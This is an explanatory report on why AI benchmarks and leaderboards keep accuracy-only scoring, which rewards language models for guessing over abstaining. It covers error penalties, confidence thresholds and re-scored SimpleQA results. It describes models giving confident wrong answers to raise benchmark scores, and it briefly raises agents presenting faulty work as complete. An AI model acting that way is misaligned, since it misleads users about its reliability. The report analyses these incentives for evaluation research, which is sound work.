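# Why benchmark maintainers and leaderboards keep accuracy-only scoring

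## What accuracy-only scoring is and how widely it is used

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks and a rule for grading the responses. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, run their models on benchmarks during development and report the results at release. A benchmark's maintainer is the person or organization that owns its questions, grading rule and official results. A leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by their scores on one or more benchmarks. Some maintainers keep a leaderboard for their own benchmark, while other leaderboards collect benchmarks that other people wrote.

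Most of the influential benchmarks use accuracy-only scoring, in which a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero. The share of correct answers becomes the headline metric, which people use to rank and quote the results. A wrong answer therefore scores the same as an abstention, in which the model declines to commit to an answer because it is unsure. Saying "I don't know" and asking for a missing detail are both abstentions. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) distinguishes abstentions from safety refusals because low confidence triggers an abstention, whereas a policy triggers a refusal.

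A confident falsehood, or "hallucination", can mislead a reader who can't check it, while "I don't know" only sends the reader elsewhere. The *Nature* article *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI's published guidelines for its own models rank a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. It argues that accuracy-only scoring is one reason hallucinations persist. Three of its four authors work or have worked at OpenAI, which has an interest in how leaderboards score its models, but the arithmetic behind the argument is easy to check independently.

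### Why guessing always pays

If a model has probability p of being right about a question, answering earns it p points on average and abstaining earns 0, so it scores better on average by answering whenever p is above zero. Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the question. The list of plausible responses is finite and at least one of them earns the point, so at least one must have a better than zero chance of earning it, while an abstention has no chance.

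OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, illustrates this with birthdays. A model that has no idea when somebody was born and answers "September 10" has a 1 in 365 chance of a point. Over thousands of such questions, a model that guesses will outscore one that admits it doesn't know. Blind guesses earn much more on multiple-choice tests. Ravikumar puts their expected reward at 0.25 points on MMLU, a large set of exam questions in many subjects, and on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test. On HumanEval (short programming tasks) and GSM8K (school arithmetic problems), the model has to produce its own answer, so a blind guess earns very little on average, but a wrong answer still scores no worse than no answer.

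Under accuracy-only scoring, the best policy for a test-taker that wants a high score is to always answer. This incentive affects language models through their developers. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers in effect optimize scores when they choose data, architectures and algorithms. Ravikumar describes a more direct route, in which developers train models on a benchmark's questions. The kind of GSM8K training he discusses rewards a response only when its number matches the answer key, so it never favours declining to answer.

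The incentive to guess matters more when the model knows less of the test. A model that can solve 98% of the problems can guess on only 2%, but when it knows only a fifth of the answers, whether it guesses or abstains on the rest has a large effect on any score that counts errors. The distortion is therefore worst on hard tests, and maintainers keep writing harder ones because models already score highly on the old ones. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026), in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, give accuracies above 90% on MMLU as the reason for building a new exam.

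### The error penalty and the confidence threshold

The standard remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers. Let a correct answer earn 1, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer −L, where L is the error penalty. A model with probability p of being right now earns, on average,

p − L(1 − p)

by answering. This is greater than zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). That cut-off is the confidence threshold t, the probability of being right above which answering pays:

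t = L/(1 + L), or, turned round, L = t/(1 − t).

With L = 1, a wrong answer cancels a correct one and answering pays above 50% confidence. The average score under this rule is the net score, the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones. A penalty of 3 moves the threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 moves it to 90%. Setting L = 0 brings back accuracy-only scoring, with a threshold of zero. (Readers who consult the preprint of the *Nature* article, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), will find a penalty of 2 beside the 75% threshold. That is a misprint, since the formula printed just above it gives 3.)

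A maintainer who dislikes negative marks can create the same incentive by giving 1 for a correct answer, t for an abstention and 0 for an error. Subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 − t converts this scale into the penalty scale, so models rank in the same order on both. Kalai and colleagues prefer the reward version because it is easier to grasp. If an abstention earns 75% of the credit, a model gains by answering only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

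Abstention-aware scoring is any rule that scores an abstention above a wrong answer. The idea is old, and Kalai and colleagues cite a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on the trade-off between errors and rejections in automatic recognition. They add a distinction between open rubrics, where the question states how errors and abstentions are scored, and closed rubrics, where it does not.

### Two OpenAI models on SimpleQA

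SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as when Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president of Mexico. A language model grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Kalai and colleagues tested two OpenAI models on it, GPT-5-mini and the older o4-mini, first with a closed rubric and then with an open one that had no penalty and came with instructions to make a best guess. The net scores in the last column are subtractions based on their percentages.

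| Model and condition | Correct | Wrong | Unanswered | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, closed rubric | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 | −4.8 |
| o4-mini, closed rubric | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini, open rubric, no penalty | 21.8 | 76.7 | 1.5 | −54.9 |
| o4-mini, open rubric, no penalty | 20.2 | 79.3 | 0.4 | −59.1 |

Under a closed rubric, o4-mini scores 4.6 points higher than GPT-5-mini on accuracy because it answered nearly every question. About 21% of its attempts were right, and it got more than three-quarters of the test wrong. GPT-5-mini attempted 36.8% of the questions and got about 43% of those right. On net score, GPT-5-mini leads by more than 51 points.

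A small penalty for wrong answers is enough to cause the reversal. The two scores, 16.0 − 20.8L and 20.6 − 76.8L, are equal when the penalty L is 4.6/56.0, or about 0.08, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of roughly 8%. Anyone who thinks a wrong answer does even a tenth as much harm as a correct answer does good should prefer GPT-5-mini. OpenAI's earlier figures for the same comparison differ somewhat (22% correct and 26% wrong for GPT-5-mini, 24% and 75% for o4-mini) but give the same result, with a lower break-even penalty of about 0.04.

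Both net scores are negative, though, so a program that replied "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions would score zero and beat both models. With L = 1, answering raises the expected score only if the answer is more likely right than wrong, and both models' answers were wrong more often than right. The result still looks absurd for a test of knowledge, which is one source of the resistance to penalties.

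The lower half of the table shows that when both models were told to guess, GPT-5-mini was more accurate, 21.8% to 20.2%, a difference that Kalai and colleagues found statistically significant. Its earlier deficit came from declining to answer. With guessing, its correct answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its wrong answers by 55.9, nearly ten new errors for every new correct answer, but an accuracy-only leaderboard would record the change as an improvement.

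A benchmark maintainer can design a grading rule and still have little say over which score a company announces. SimpleQA's grader marks each answer correct, incorrect or not attempted, so anyone who runs a model on it can get a net score by subtracting the wrong answers from the correct ones. Kalai and colleagues remark that people nevertheless often quote plain accuracy for SimpleQA, contrary to its creators' intentions.

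### Ten benchmarks on four leaderboards

To find out how common accuracy-only scoring is, Kalai and colleagues examined four leaderboards they judged influential, reasoning that the field produces many tests but few get much attention. Two of the leaderboards collect existing benchmarks, and the other two each belong to a single benchmark.

One of the collections is the Capabilities leaderboard of HELM, a large evaluation project at Stanford University. It covers five tests and was the first leaderboard on the project's site in June 2025. The other is the Open LLM Leaderboard of Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models. It averages six tests and stopped receiving updates in 2025. Three tests appear on both leaderboards, so together they contribute eight different tests. The last two tests are SWE-bench, in which a model has to repair real software, and Humanity's Last Exam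 (HLE), a set of 2,500 expert-level questions that appeared first in the list of leaderboards at the data company Scale AI. The table draws on the gradings listed in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*.

| Benchmark | Leaderboard | How the grader decides | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | HELM, Open LLM | Multiple-choice accuracy | None |
| GPQA | HELM, Open LLM | Multiple-choice accuracy | None |
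| IFEval | HELM, Open LLM | A program checks whether the response follows the instructions | None |
| Omni-MATH | HELM | A language model compares the answer with the key | None |
| WildBench | HELM | A language model gives 1 to 10 points | Partial |
| BBH | Open LLM | Multiple choice or exact match | None |
| MATH (hardest level) | Open LLM | A language model compares the answer with the key | None |
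| MuSR | Open LLM | Multiple-choice accuracy | None |
| SWE-bench | Its own | The repaired code passes the unit tests | None |
| HLE | Its own | Multiple choice or comparison with the key | None |

WildBench, the only one of the ten tests that leaves room for partial credit, consists of requests that real users made to chatbots. Its rubric gives 1 or 2 points to a response that makes no sense, 3 or 4 to a poor one that does not help the user in a meaningful way, and 5 or 6 to a fair one with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations. "I don't know" does not help the user, so it would probably score 3 or 4, below a fair response that contains hallucinations, which is the reverse of abstention-aware scoring. Kalai and colleagues infer this ranking from the wording of the rubric, and a grading model might give a well-explained abstention a higher score.

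Researchers with a thesis picked the ten tests for their prominence, so the tests are not a random sample. The choice is still defensible because companies used these tests. Kalai and colleagues note that Google reported results on GPQA, SWE-bench and HLE in its documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and that OpenAI had published results on several of the ten. They also acknowledge that HELM as a whole contains hundreds of evaluations, some of which give credit for "I don't know". Their example is BBQ, a test of social bias. One BBQ question describes a Christian and a Muslim fleeing the scene of a bombing and asks who probably planted the bomb. The correct option is that nobody can tell, so a model earns the point by reasoning that the question has no answer. Even on these HELM tests, a model gets no credit for admitting that it lacks a fact other people know.

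The way leaderboards choose their tests helps explain why accuracy-only scoring is so uniform. HELM's criteria were that a test should be recent, still challenging for the best models, and of good quality, which included being reproducible. The Open LLM Leaderboard used similar criteria. One of its six tests, BBH, consists of 23 tasks selected from a larger collection, all with multiple-choice or exact-match grading. A preference for answers that a program can check against a key favours right-or-wrong grading, without anyone having decided that abstentions deserve zero.

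HLE also publishes a calibration error, which measures how far models' stated confidence in their answers departs from their actual rate of success. For most models it was above 70%, which is very poor. Kalai and colleagues object that this is no substitute for counting hallucinations. A model that answered every question wrongly with 0% confidence would have a perfect calibration error, while one that answered every question correctly with 0% confidence would have the worst possible. The calibration error can reveal overconfidence, but a model can improve it without withholding any wrong answers.

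### What developers quote at launches now

These snapshots date from mid-2025, and the popular tests have changed since. Recent launches feature harder exams and tests of agents, meaning models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Ravikumar, writing in September 2026, still names MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K as the benchmarks that dominate leaderboards, which was a fair description some years ago.

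The older tests still in use have kept their grading. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, is multiple choice and has no "I don't know" option. For HLE, Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam Text Only (Preview)* ranks each model by how many others score better by a statistically significant margin, based on confidence intervals. This guards against reading too much into small differences in accuracy but does not address guessing, although the same page describes current models as systematically overconfident. The information is also lost to people who reuse the results. The Stanford AIMS Lab publishes a table of individual HLE responses in which 1 means correct and 0 means incorrect, with a separate mark only for missing observations. The table has no value for an abstention, so nobody can compute a net score from it.

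OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published at the model's launch in September 2026, lists scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. The model failed so rarely on these tests that it hardly matters how they score abstentions. It matters more on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, where the model scored 72.6%. An agent abstains by stopping to report that it cannot finish the job. The score does not show how many failed runs ended with such a report and how many ended with faulty work presented as complete, which an employer would want to know.

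Some newer tests have moved away from one point per correct answer. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes several that OpenAI cited for its November release:

- Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional assignments, has a measure that gives partial credit. This softens the line between success and failure, but partial credit is a payment for progress, so by itself it offers an agent nothing extra for reporting that it is stuck.
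- AA-AnalystAgent puts questions about real spreadsheets and reports, and the published figure counts those that the model answered correctly on all five independent attempts.
- Harvey LAB-AA sets legal assignments. On its main measure, a submission with a material factual error, such as an invented citation, scores zero.

The legal test comes closest to penalizing hallucination. A model that adds a fictitious case to an otherwise sound memorandum scores zero, so leaving out a doubtful detail can be the better choice. But no score is lower than zero, and a submission must meet every requirement to pass. If the doubtful detail is required, the model fails if it admits that it could not find the detail, and also fails if it invents one, unless nobody notices.

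Testing a model several times and requiring a correct answer every time also reduces the reward for luck. If the model has a one in four chance of guessing correctly and guesses independently each time, it will be right five times in a row about once in a thousand tries. If it repeats the same guess, its chance stays at one in four. Either way, guessing scores no worse than abstaining.

Google DeepMind's *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), released in November, takes this approach further. It has 544 prompts that people solve easily and leading models sometimes fail, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The prompts come in families of four close variants, and the headline metric credits a model only for succeeding consistently across repeated runs and across the variants. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on single attempts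 and averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure. Kelly and colleagues define reliability as consistently producing correct outputs, so a model that declined one variant would lose the family just as if it had answered wrongly. That is reasonable for elementary tasks, where there is little merit in being unsure. But it means that even a benchmark devoted to reliability, released more than a year after the preprint on guessing, measures reliability only by correct answers.

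The composite index from the company Artificial Analysis comes closest to being a counterexample, because it includes a knowledge test that penalizes errors. But Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) singles out the accuracy part of that test when it describes the strengths of GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Why the remedy is rarely the headline

Few benchmark maintainers and leaderboards rank models by a score that penalizes errors, although the formula fits on one line and the reasoning behind it is decades old. Where a grader already separates wrong answers from abstentions, the new score takes no extra work to compute.

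One reason given for keeping accuracy-only scoring is that new scores would not be comparable with those of earlier models, and that comparison is much of what makes a benchmark useful. Another is that no single penalty for wrong answers suits every question, since the right penalty for getting an acronym wrong would be wrong for misstating the load limit of a lift. Some doubt that graders can reliably tell an abstention from a hedged or partial answer, and if they can't, the new score would add noise. Others hold that a capability test should measure what a model can get right, and that separate tests should measure its caution. The first developer to make its model abstain more may also lose ground to competitors, because the model would rank lower on every leaderboard that still counts only correct answers. Kalai and colleagues report an experiment in which a technique that reduced errors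 also lowered accuracy.

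## The case for keeping scores comparable with earlier results

A score of 46% on HLE means little by itself. It is useful because dozens of other models answered the same questions under the same grading rule, and people use those scores to judge how fast models are improving and whether a new release is better than the one before. A maintainer who starts deducting points for wrong answers begins a new series with no earlier scores. The old accuracies remain correct, but readers cannot compare an old accuracy of 43% with a new net score of −5, even when both describe the same model, as they can on SimpleQA.

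To fill the new series, the maintainer would have to rerun the old models, which can be expensive. Epoch AI, the research organization that maintains FrontierMath, lets a model use up to a million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) on each problem, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. One run through all 338 problems could therefore take 338 million tokens. Other models can't be rerun because their developers have withdrawn them. Models used as graders can become unavailable too. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company twice replaced a grading model in the first half of 2026 because the developer had deprecated the old one.

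Scores that aren't comparable also cause confusion. OpenAI announced in December 2024 that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, and four months later Epoch measured about 10%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* points out that OpenAI had tested a prerelease version of the model and that the benchmark had changed in the meantime. A reader who saw only the two percentages could easily have attributed the whole gap to exaggeration.

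Maintainers care about keeping scores comparable with earlier results. Artificial Analysis runs HLE with the original prompts and fixes the scale on which one of its tests enters its composite index, so that the test's contribution stays stable over time. In the *Task Configuration Reference*, part of the manual for a widely used evaluation program, EleutherAI tells contributors to raise a test's version number after any breaking change and to document what they changed. Neither maintainer gives continuity as a reason for rejecting penalties, so the argument has to be inferred from how they handle other changes.

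### Multiple choice with no way to abstain

For some tests the obstacle is also technical. EleutherAI, a research group, maintains an evaluation harness, a program that puts a benchmark's questions to a model and computes the score. EleutherAI's *Concepts & Architecture* explains that on a multiple-choice task the harness computes the probability the model gives to each listed option as a continuation of the question, rather than asking the model to write an answer. The code in EleutherAI's *Metrics* then takes the option with the highest probability and awards one point if it matches the key.

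The harness records the most probable option as the model's answer, so every question gets one. A model that gives the correct option 26% and the others 25%, 25% and 24% earns the same point as a model that gives the correct option 97%. A model might give "I don't know" a far higher probability than any of the four, but the harness never checks responses that aren't on the list. EleutherAI makes accuracy the default score for multiple-choice tasks. Hugging Face's *Metric List* and Aleph Alpha's *Creating Loglikelihood Tasks* describe programs that also choose among predefined options by probability.

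A maintainer who uses this method can't penalize errors more than abstentions just by changing the marks, because the method produces no abstentions. But the probabilities contain more information than accuracy uses. EleutherAI's harness already includes the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the ideal ones (1 for the correct option and 0 for the others), so lower is better. With four options, a model that puts all its probability on the correct one scores 0, a model that spreads it evenly scores 0.75, and a model that puts it all on a wrong one scores 2. Confident errors therefore score worse than uncertainty, and maintainers can calculate the score without a new run if somebody saved the probabilities.

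Another option for openly available models, Ravikumar suggests, is to infer an abstention whenever the model's probabilities are too evenly spread. The maintainer would then be abstaining on the model's behalf. This usefully measures whether the probabilities contain a warning, but a user who reads a confident sentence never sees those probabilities.

Models that write out their answers can say that they don't know, but the grading program may misrecord that answer. Artificial Analysis uses a series of text patterns to find the chosen letter in a written multiple-choice answer. If the others fail, the last pattern accepts any capital letter followed by a space or punctuation mark. Applied literally to "I don't know", it would record a choice of option I on a ten-option test such as MMLU-Pro, which Artificial Analysis has since retired. This is a small programming problem, and it doesn't arise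 on SimpleQA, HLE or FrontierMath, whose grading doesn't rely on extracting a letter this way. It affects many older tests but few of the hard ones on which guessing distorts scores the most.

### Re-scoring responses that already exist

Maintainers often change how they grade without running any model again. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis found that a 60-second time limit was failing slow but correct programs on a coding test called SciCode, so it raised the limit to 300 seconds and regraded the results. An error penalty is simpler still, since it needs only the shares of correct and wrong answers. Ravikumar applied two penalties to SimpleQA results that OpenAI had published in 2024:

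| Model, in order of accuracy | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Score at L = 1 (rank) | Score at L = 2 (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7 | 48.1 | −5.4 (1) | −53.5 (5) |
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 60.8 | −22.6 (6) | −83.4 (6) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 | 36.1 | −7.2 (2) | −43.3 (3) |
| Claude 3 Opus | 23.5 | 36.9 | −13.4 (3) | −50.3 (4) |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.6 | 90.5 | −81.9 (8) | −172.4 (8) |
| o1-mini | 8.1 | 63.4 | −55.3 (7) | −118.7 (7) |
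| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7 | 19.3 | −13.6 (4) | −32.9 (1) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1 | 19.6 | −14.5 (5) | −34.1 (2) |

GPT-4o drops from second place to sixth under either penalty, and Claude 3 Sonnet rises from seventh on accuracy to first at L = 2. So a maintainer can extend a new series of scores back to models that nobody can run any more, if somebody kept the responses or at least separate counts of errors and abstentions. The Stanford table of HLE responses would not be enough, because it records only right and wrong.

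Ravikumar cautions that the new ranking applies a penalty to answers the models had already given. Claude 3 Sonnet left 75% of the questions unanswered without being told of any penalty. If o1-preview had been told that errors would lose two points, it might have withheld its weakest answers and finished higher.

Instructions can greatly change how often a model abstains. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to guess, it almost stopped abstaining. Someone who saved and re-scored only those responses would have wrongly concluded that the model hardly ever abstains.

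FrontierMath's prompt states that an incorrect answer and a missing answer both earn 0 points, and the evaluation program requires the model to submit an answer once it has used 660,000 tokens. Deducting points for errors in those stored answers would penalize models for following the instructions. Re-scoring is much fairer on a test like SimpleQA, whose usual prompt doesn't mention scoring.

HLE's prompt asks for a confidence between 0% and 100% with every answer, so a maintainer could treat answers below a chosen confidence as abstentions and see how the score changes as the threshold rises. Ravikumar notes that a real curve of this kind requires a confidence for each question. But the confidences HLE collects are unreliable. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, the official leaderboard, shows calibration errors from 20% to 89%, and the grading prompt that Artificial Analysis took over from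 HLE's creators has the grader record 100% when a model states no confidence. A model that claims to be 95% sure of everything would gain nothing, because no threshold could separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

Joining old results to new ones can also exaggerate progress. If a maintainer re-scores old models with a penalty that their prompts didn't mention, but explains the penalty in the prompts for new models, only the new models can adjust their answers to it. The simplest way to avoid this is to leave the prompt unchanged. Accuracy and the penalized score then come from the same responses, and both series continue without a gap.

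Telling models about the penalty would give better evidence of what they can do, but it would also change their accuracy, as the instruction to guess did for GPT-5-mini. A maintainer who wanted to disclose the penalty and still keep accuracy scores comparable with earlier results would have to run every new model twice. Ravikumar counts lost comparability as a real drawback of reform, one that a period of parallel reporting could offset. If the prompt stays the same, hardly any comparability is lost.

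### How often maintainers break their own series

The continuity argument would carry more weight if maintainers rarely changed their tests, but in 2025 and 2026 they changed them often.

HLE's maintainers cut it to a final 2,500 questions in April 2025, a few months after its release. They removed errors that the public had reported through a bounty program. They also looked for questions that a model answered correctly with a search engine but incorrectly without one, and deleted those whose answers were easy to find on the web. They replaced some of the removed questions with reserve questions. Scale Labs moved the earlier results to a "Legacy" section and reported that models performed similarly on both versions. In September 2026 the Center for AI Safety released a new version of HLE-Rolling, a continually corrected offshoot of the exam in which harder questions have replaced some easy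 ones. Scale Labs calls HLE-Rolling a "seamless migration path" for when the best models reach the original's noise ceiling, where flaws in the questions hide further progress.

Epoch AI revised FrontierMath more extensively. In May 2026 it announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later it corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original set. Scores rose across the board and rankings stayed similar, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The new series was incomplete at first, and Epoch said in a post that appears in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* that it had filled in the new scores for a selection of notable models.

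OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up selection of 500 SWE-bench tasks that it had created in 2024 and that developers had made a standard figure at model launches. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explains the decision and advises others to stop too. Engineers had examined 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently and found material flaws in 59.4% of them. One test, for example, required a specific function name that the task description never mentioned. OpenAI also found that leading models could reproduce some of the original fixes from memory. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, whose scores do not continue the old series.

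Artificial Analysis changed its index more often than anyone else here, with nine versions between January and November 2026. Some changes were small. When it replaced the graders for three tests in August, most models' scores moved by less than a point and the largest gain was 2.7 points (Artificial Analysis, 2026). It moved all its published scores to the new version and described regular updates as a way to keep the index useful to developers. Other changes were much larger, and only two of the January tests, AA-Omniscience and CritPt, remained in November, both in revised editions.

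### What errors and saturation have that guessing lacks

In most of these cases, the maintainer could point to a visible fault. If an answer key is wrong, a developer whose model answered correctly can complain, and anyone can check the complaint. A lucky guess prompts no such complaint, because the answer matches a correct key and the developer who gained the point has no reason to object. Saturation is also easy to see, because the top scores crowd together and the leaderboard no longer separates the best models. But an accuracy-only leaderboard can reward guessing and still rank models without any visible problem.

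The repairs to HLE and FrontierMath also left the order of models largely unchanged, so the maintainers could present the result as the same test with fewer mistakes. Judging by Ravikumar's figures, penalties would probably be far more disruptive, with GPT-4o falling four places and every model scoring below zero. This difference is the strongest support for the continuity argument, because a penalty changes what a benchmark measures, whereas a correction helps it measure what it was always meant to.

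Even so, maintainers sometimes give up comparability with earlier results to make comparisons between models fairer. One way of scoring multiple-choice questions, which GPT-3's developers used for most of their tasks, divides an option's log-probability by its length in tokens. EleutherAI left this method out of the harness because models that split text differently would get different scores for the same probabilities. The omission made results harder to compare with GPT-3's published ones. The same fairness argument supports abstention-aware scoring, because under accuracy-only scoring two models with equal knowledge can get different accuracies if only one of them guesses.

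Keeping scores comparable is a fair reason not to change the scoring rule in the middle of a version, but a weak reason to keep the rule in a new version, because the maintainer has to start a new series of scores anyway. Epoch still scored wrong and missing answers equally when it released the corrected FrontierMath. But when Artificial Analysis released a new version of its index in January 2026, it removed three accuracy-only tests and added AA-Omniscience, which measures hallucination as well as knowledge.

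## The case that no single penalty suits every user

A leaderboard has to rank its models in one order. Under abstention-aware scoring, that order depends on the error penalty, and the right penalty depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. An error does almost no harm to someone settling an argument about a film, but it could lead a pharmacist looking up a dose to harm a patient. Any single penalty in the headline metric will be too high for some users and too low for others. Accuracy-only scoring appears to let maintainers avoid the choice, because it has no penalty to set.

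The people who describe this problem most plainly want to change the scoring. Kalai and colleagues say a key challenge is that the value of a response is subjective and depends on context. In their example, overstating a lift's capacity on its sign is worse than giving a student an answer with a small mistake. Understating the capacity would only make people wait for the next lift, so even two errors on the same question can have very different consequences. Ravikumar says creative writing, medical questions and legal advice differ in how serious a wrong answer is, and concludes that no single threshold fits them all.

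### What a maintainer has to choose

Users may value correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers very differently, but Ravikumar points out that only the confidence threshold those values imply affects the ranking. If a correct answer is worth $10 to a user, an abstention is worth nothing and an error costs $30, the penalty is 3 and the threshold is 75%. A maintainer therefore has to pick only the threshold, a single number between 0 and 100%.

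A single penalty suits a user only if every error on the test harms the user about equally. A benchmark that covers many subjects, as HLE does, could set a separate penalty for each, but the maintainer would then have to defend dozens of numbers.

### Accuracy is a penalty of zero

Maintainers who keep accuracy-only scoring are also choosing a penalty, L = 0. That penalty is right for users who must always give an answer, or who can check every answer without effort or expense, such as a programmer whose tests catch every faulty attempt. It is too low for everyone else. OpenAI's guidelines rank giving no answer above giving a wrong one, which rules out a penalty of zero but doesn't settle how large it should be. Uncertainty about the right penalty is therefore a poor reason to choose zero, the lowest value in the range.

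The remaining defence of accuracy-only scoring is that a penalty of zero is the convention, so nobody has to justify it. On Ravikumar's figures, OpenAI's o1-preview would have ranked first among eight models on SimpleQA with a penalty of 1, and fifth with a penalty of 2. OpenAI could reasonably have asked a maintainer who chose 2 to explain why. Maintainers who report accuracy are rarely asked why they chose zero, although they would have no better answer.

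### How much the order changes

Kalai and colleagues ran four leading models on SimpleQA in February 2026, using its usual closed-rubric prompt. The first two columns below show their results, where 1.00 is a perfect score. The other columns are calculated from those two by subtraction and division, so rounding may have shifted them by about a point.

| Model | Score at L = 0 (accuracy) | Score at L = 1 (net score) | Wrong | Unanswered | Right when it answers |
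|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.43 | 28% | 1% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 44% | 7% | 53% |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 47% | 4% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 30% | 33% | 55% |

Claude Opus 4.5 is last on accuracy, 12 points behind GPT-5 and Grok 4, but second on net score. It left a third of the questions unanswered, while the other three models answered nearly everything. Chance might explain its two-point lead over GPT-5 on net score, but a 12-point deficit is far too large to have disappeared by chance. The experiment used each model's default settings, and Kalai and colleagues caution that it is not a controlled comparison of the four.

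Gemini 3 Pro stays first at any penalty because it has the most correct answers and the fewest wrong ones. GPT-5 likewise stays ahead of Grok 4. The penalty affects the order of two models only when one has both more correct answers and more wrong ones. This is true of two of the six pairs here, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, and Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4. Both pairs switch order at a penalty somewhat below 1.

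The ranking of the older models in Ravikumar's table, where GPT-4o fell four places, was more sensitive to the penalty. By the same test, the order of 17 of the 28 pairs depends on it. Five of those 17 reverse at a penalty below 0.1, so even a very small penalty would reorder the models that mostly guessed. The last pair reverses at about 1.7, and above that the models rank from the fewest wrong answers to the most. Ravikumar also warns against reading too much into small gaps, since only 1.1 points separate the models in third, fourth and fifth place at L = 1.

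A maintainer has to decide whether to tell the models about the penalty, which can matter as much as its size. When Kalai and colleagues added the scoring rule to each question, with the equivalent of L = 1, the net scores were 0.46 for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.22 for Grok 4, 0.18 for GPT-5 and 0.14 for Claude Opus 4.5. The bottom three reversed their earlier order. Grok 4 gained 20 points once it had a reason to abstain, while Claude Opus 4.5, which already abstained often, gained 7. Claude's second place under the usual prompt therefore came largely from abstaining often by default, and it was no better than the others at judging when an answer was worth the risk.

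### A program that never answers

A program that abstains on every question beats all eight models in Ravikumar's table at both penalties, just as it beat GPT-5-mini and o4-mini on net score. None of the eight was right on more than 47.0% of the questions it attempted, and even at a penalty of 1, a model must be right on more than 50% to beat abstaining.

Newer models have the same trouble at higher penalties. Kalai and colleagues also ran the four models in the table above at stated thresholds of 75% and 90%, which correspond to penalties of 3 and 9. All four scored below zero at both settings, so each would have done better by never answering. Kalai and colleagues take this as a sign of strong overconfidence, because the models had been told the rule and could have withheld doubtful answers.

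A leaderboard with an empty program in first place would embarrass its maintainer, and Ravikumar concedes that it would be useless as a signal of capability. But he maintains that the ranking would be correct. A model beats the empty program exactly when its accuracy on attempted questions is higher than the threshold. If no model reaches the threshold, a user with those stakes shouldn't rely on any of them for questions of this kind, and an accuracy leaderboard would never show that.

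Comparing the models with the empty program also shows that some disputes over the penalty don't matter. In Ravikumar's table, o1-preview is the best of the eight models up to a threshold of about 53%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from there to 58%, and Claude 3 Sonnet above that. But the empty program beats all eight above 47%, so anyone with a reason to consult one of them should have picked o1-preview, whatever the exact penalty for an error. Claude 3 Sonnet came first at L = 2, with only 23% of its attempts correct, because it made so few attempts.

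The choice of penalty still affects the lower places. Claude 3.5 Sonnet overtakes GPT-4o at a threshold of about 27%, where both models are well worth consulting. The penalty can also affect first place, since GPT-5-mini overtakes o4-mini at a threshold far below the one where either becomes useless.

Negative scores are partly a matter of presentation. On the scale that gives credit for abstaining, the empty program earns the threshold t. At a threshold of 75%, Gemini 3 Pro's responses to the usual prompt would earn 0.72 and the empty program 0.75. These scores are equivalent to −0.13 and 0 on the scale that penalizes errors, but they look much less absurd.

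### Publishing a score for every threshold

Ravikumar's solution is to leave the choice to the reader. A maintainer would publish each model's score across the whole range of thresholds, a presentation he calls a sweep, with the abstention rate beside it. A hospital could read the ranking at 90% and a trivia app at 10%. Applied to the four models above, under the usual prompt and with 100 as a perfect score, a short sweep looks like this:

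| Model | t = 0 | t = 50% | t = 75% | t = 90% | Abstention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 72 | 72 | 72 | 1% |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 53 | 54 | 55 | 7% |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 51 | 52 | 53 | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 54 | 62 | 67 | 33% |
| Program that never answers | 0 | 50 | 75 | 90 | 100% |

The sweep takes almost no work to produce. On this scale a model's score is its share of correct answers plus t times its share of abstentions, so plotting the score against t gives a straight line. The correct and wrong percentages determine that line, so a maintainer who publishes both has in effect published the whole sweep.

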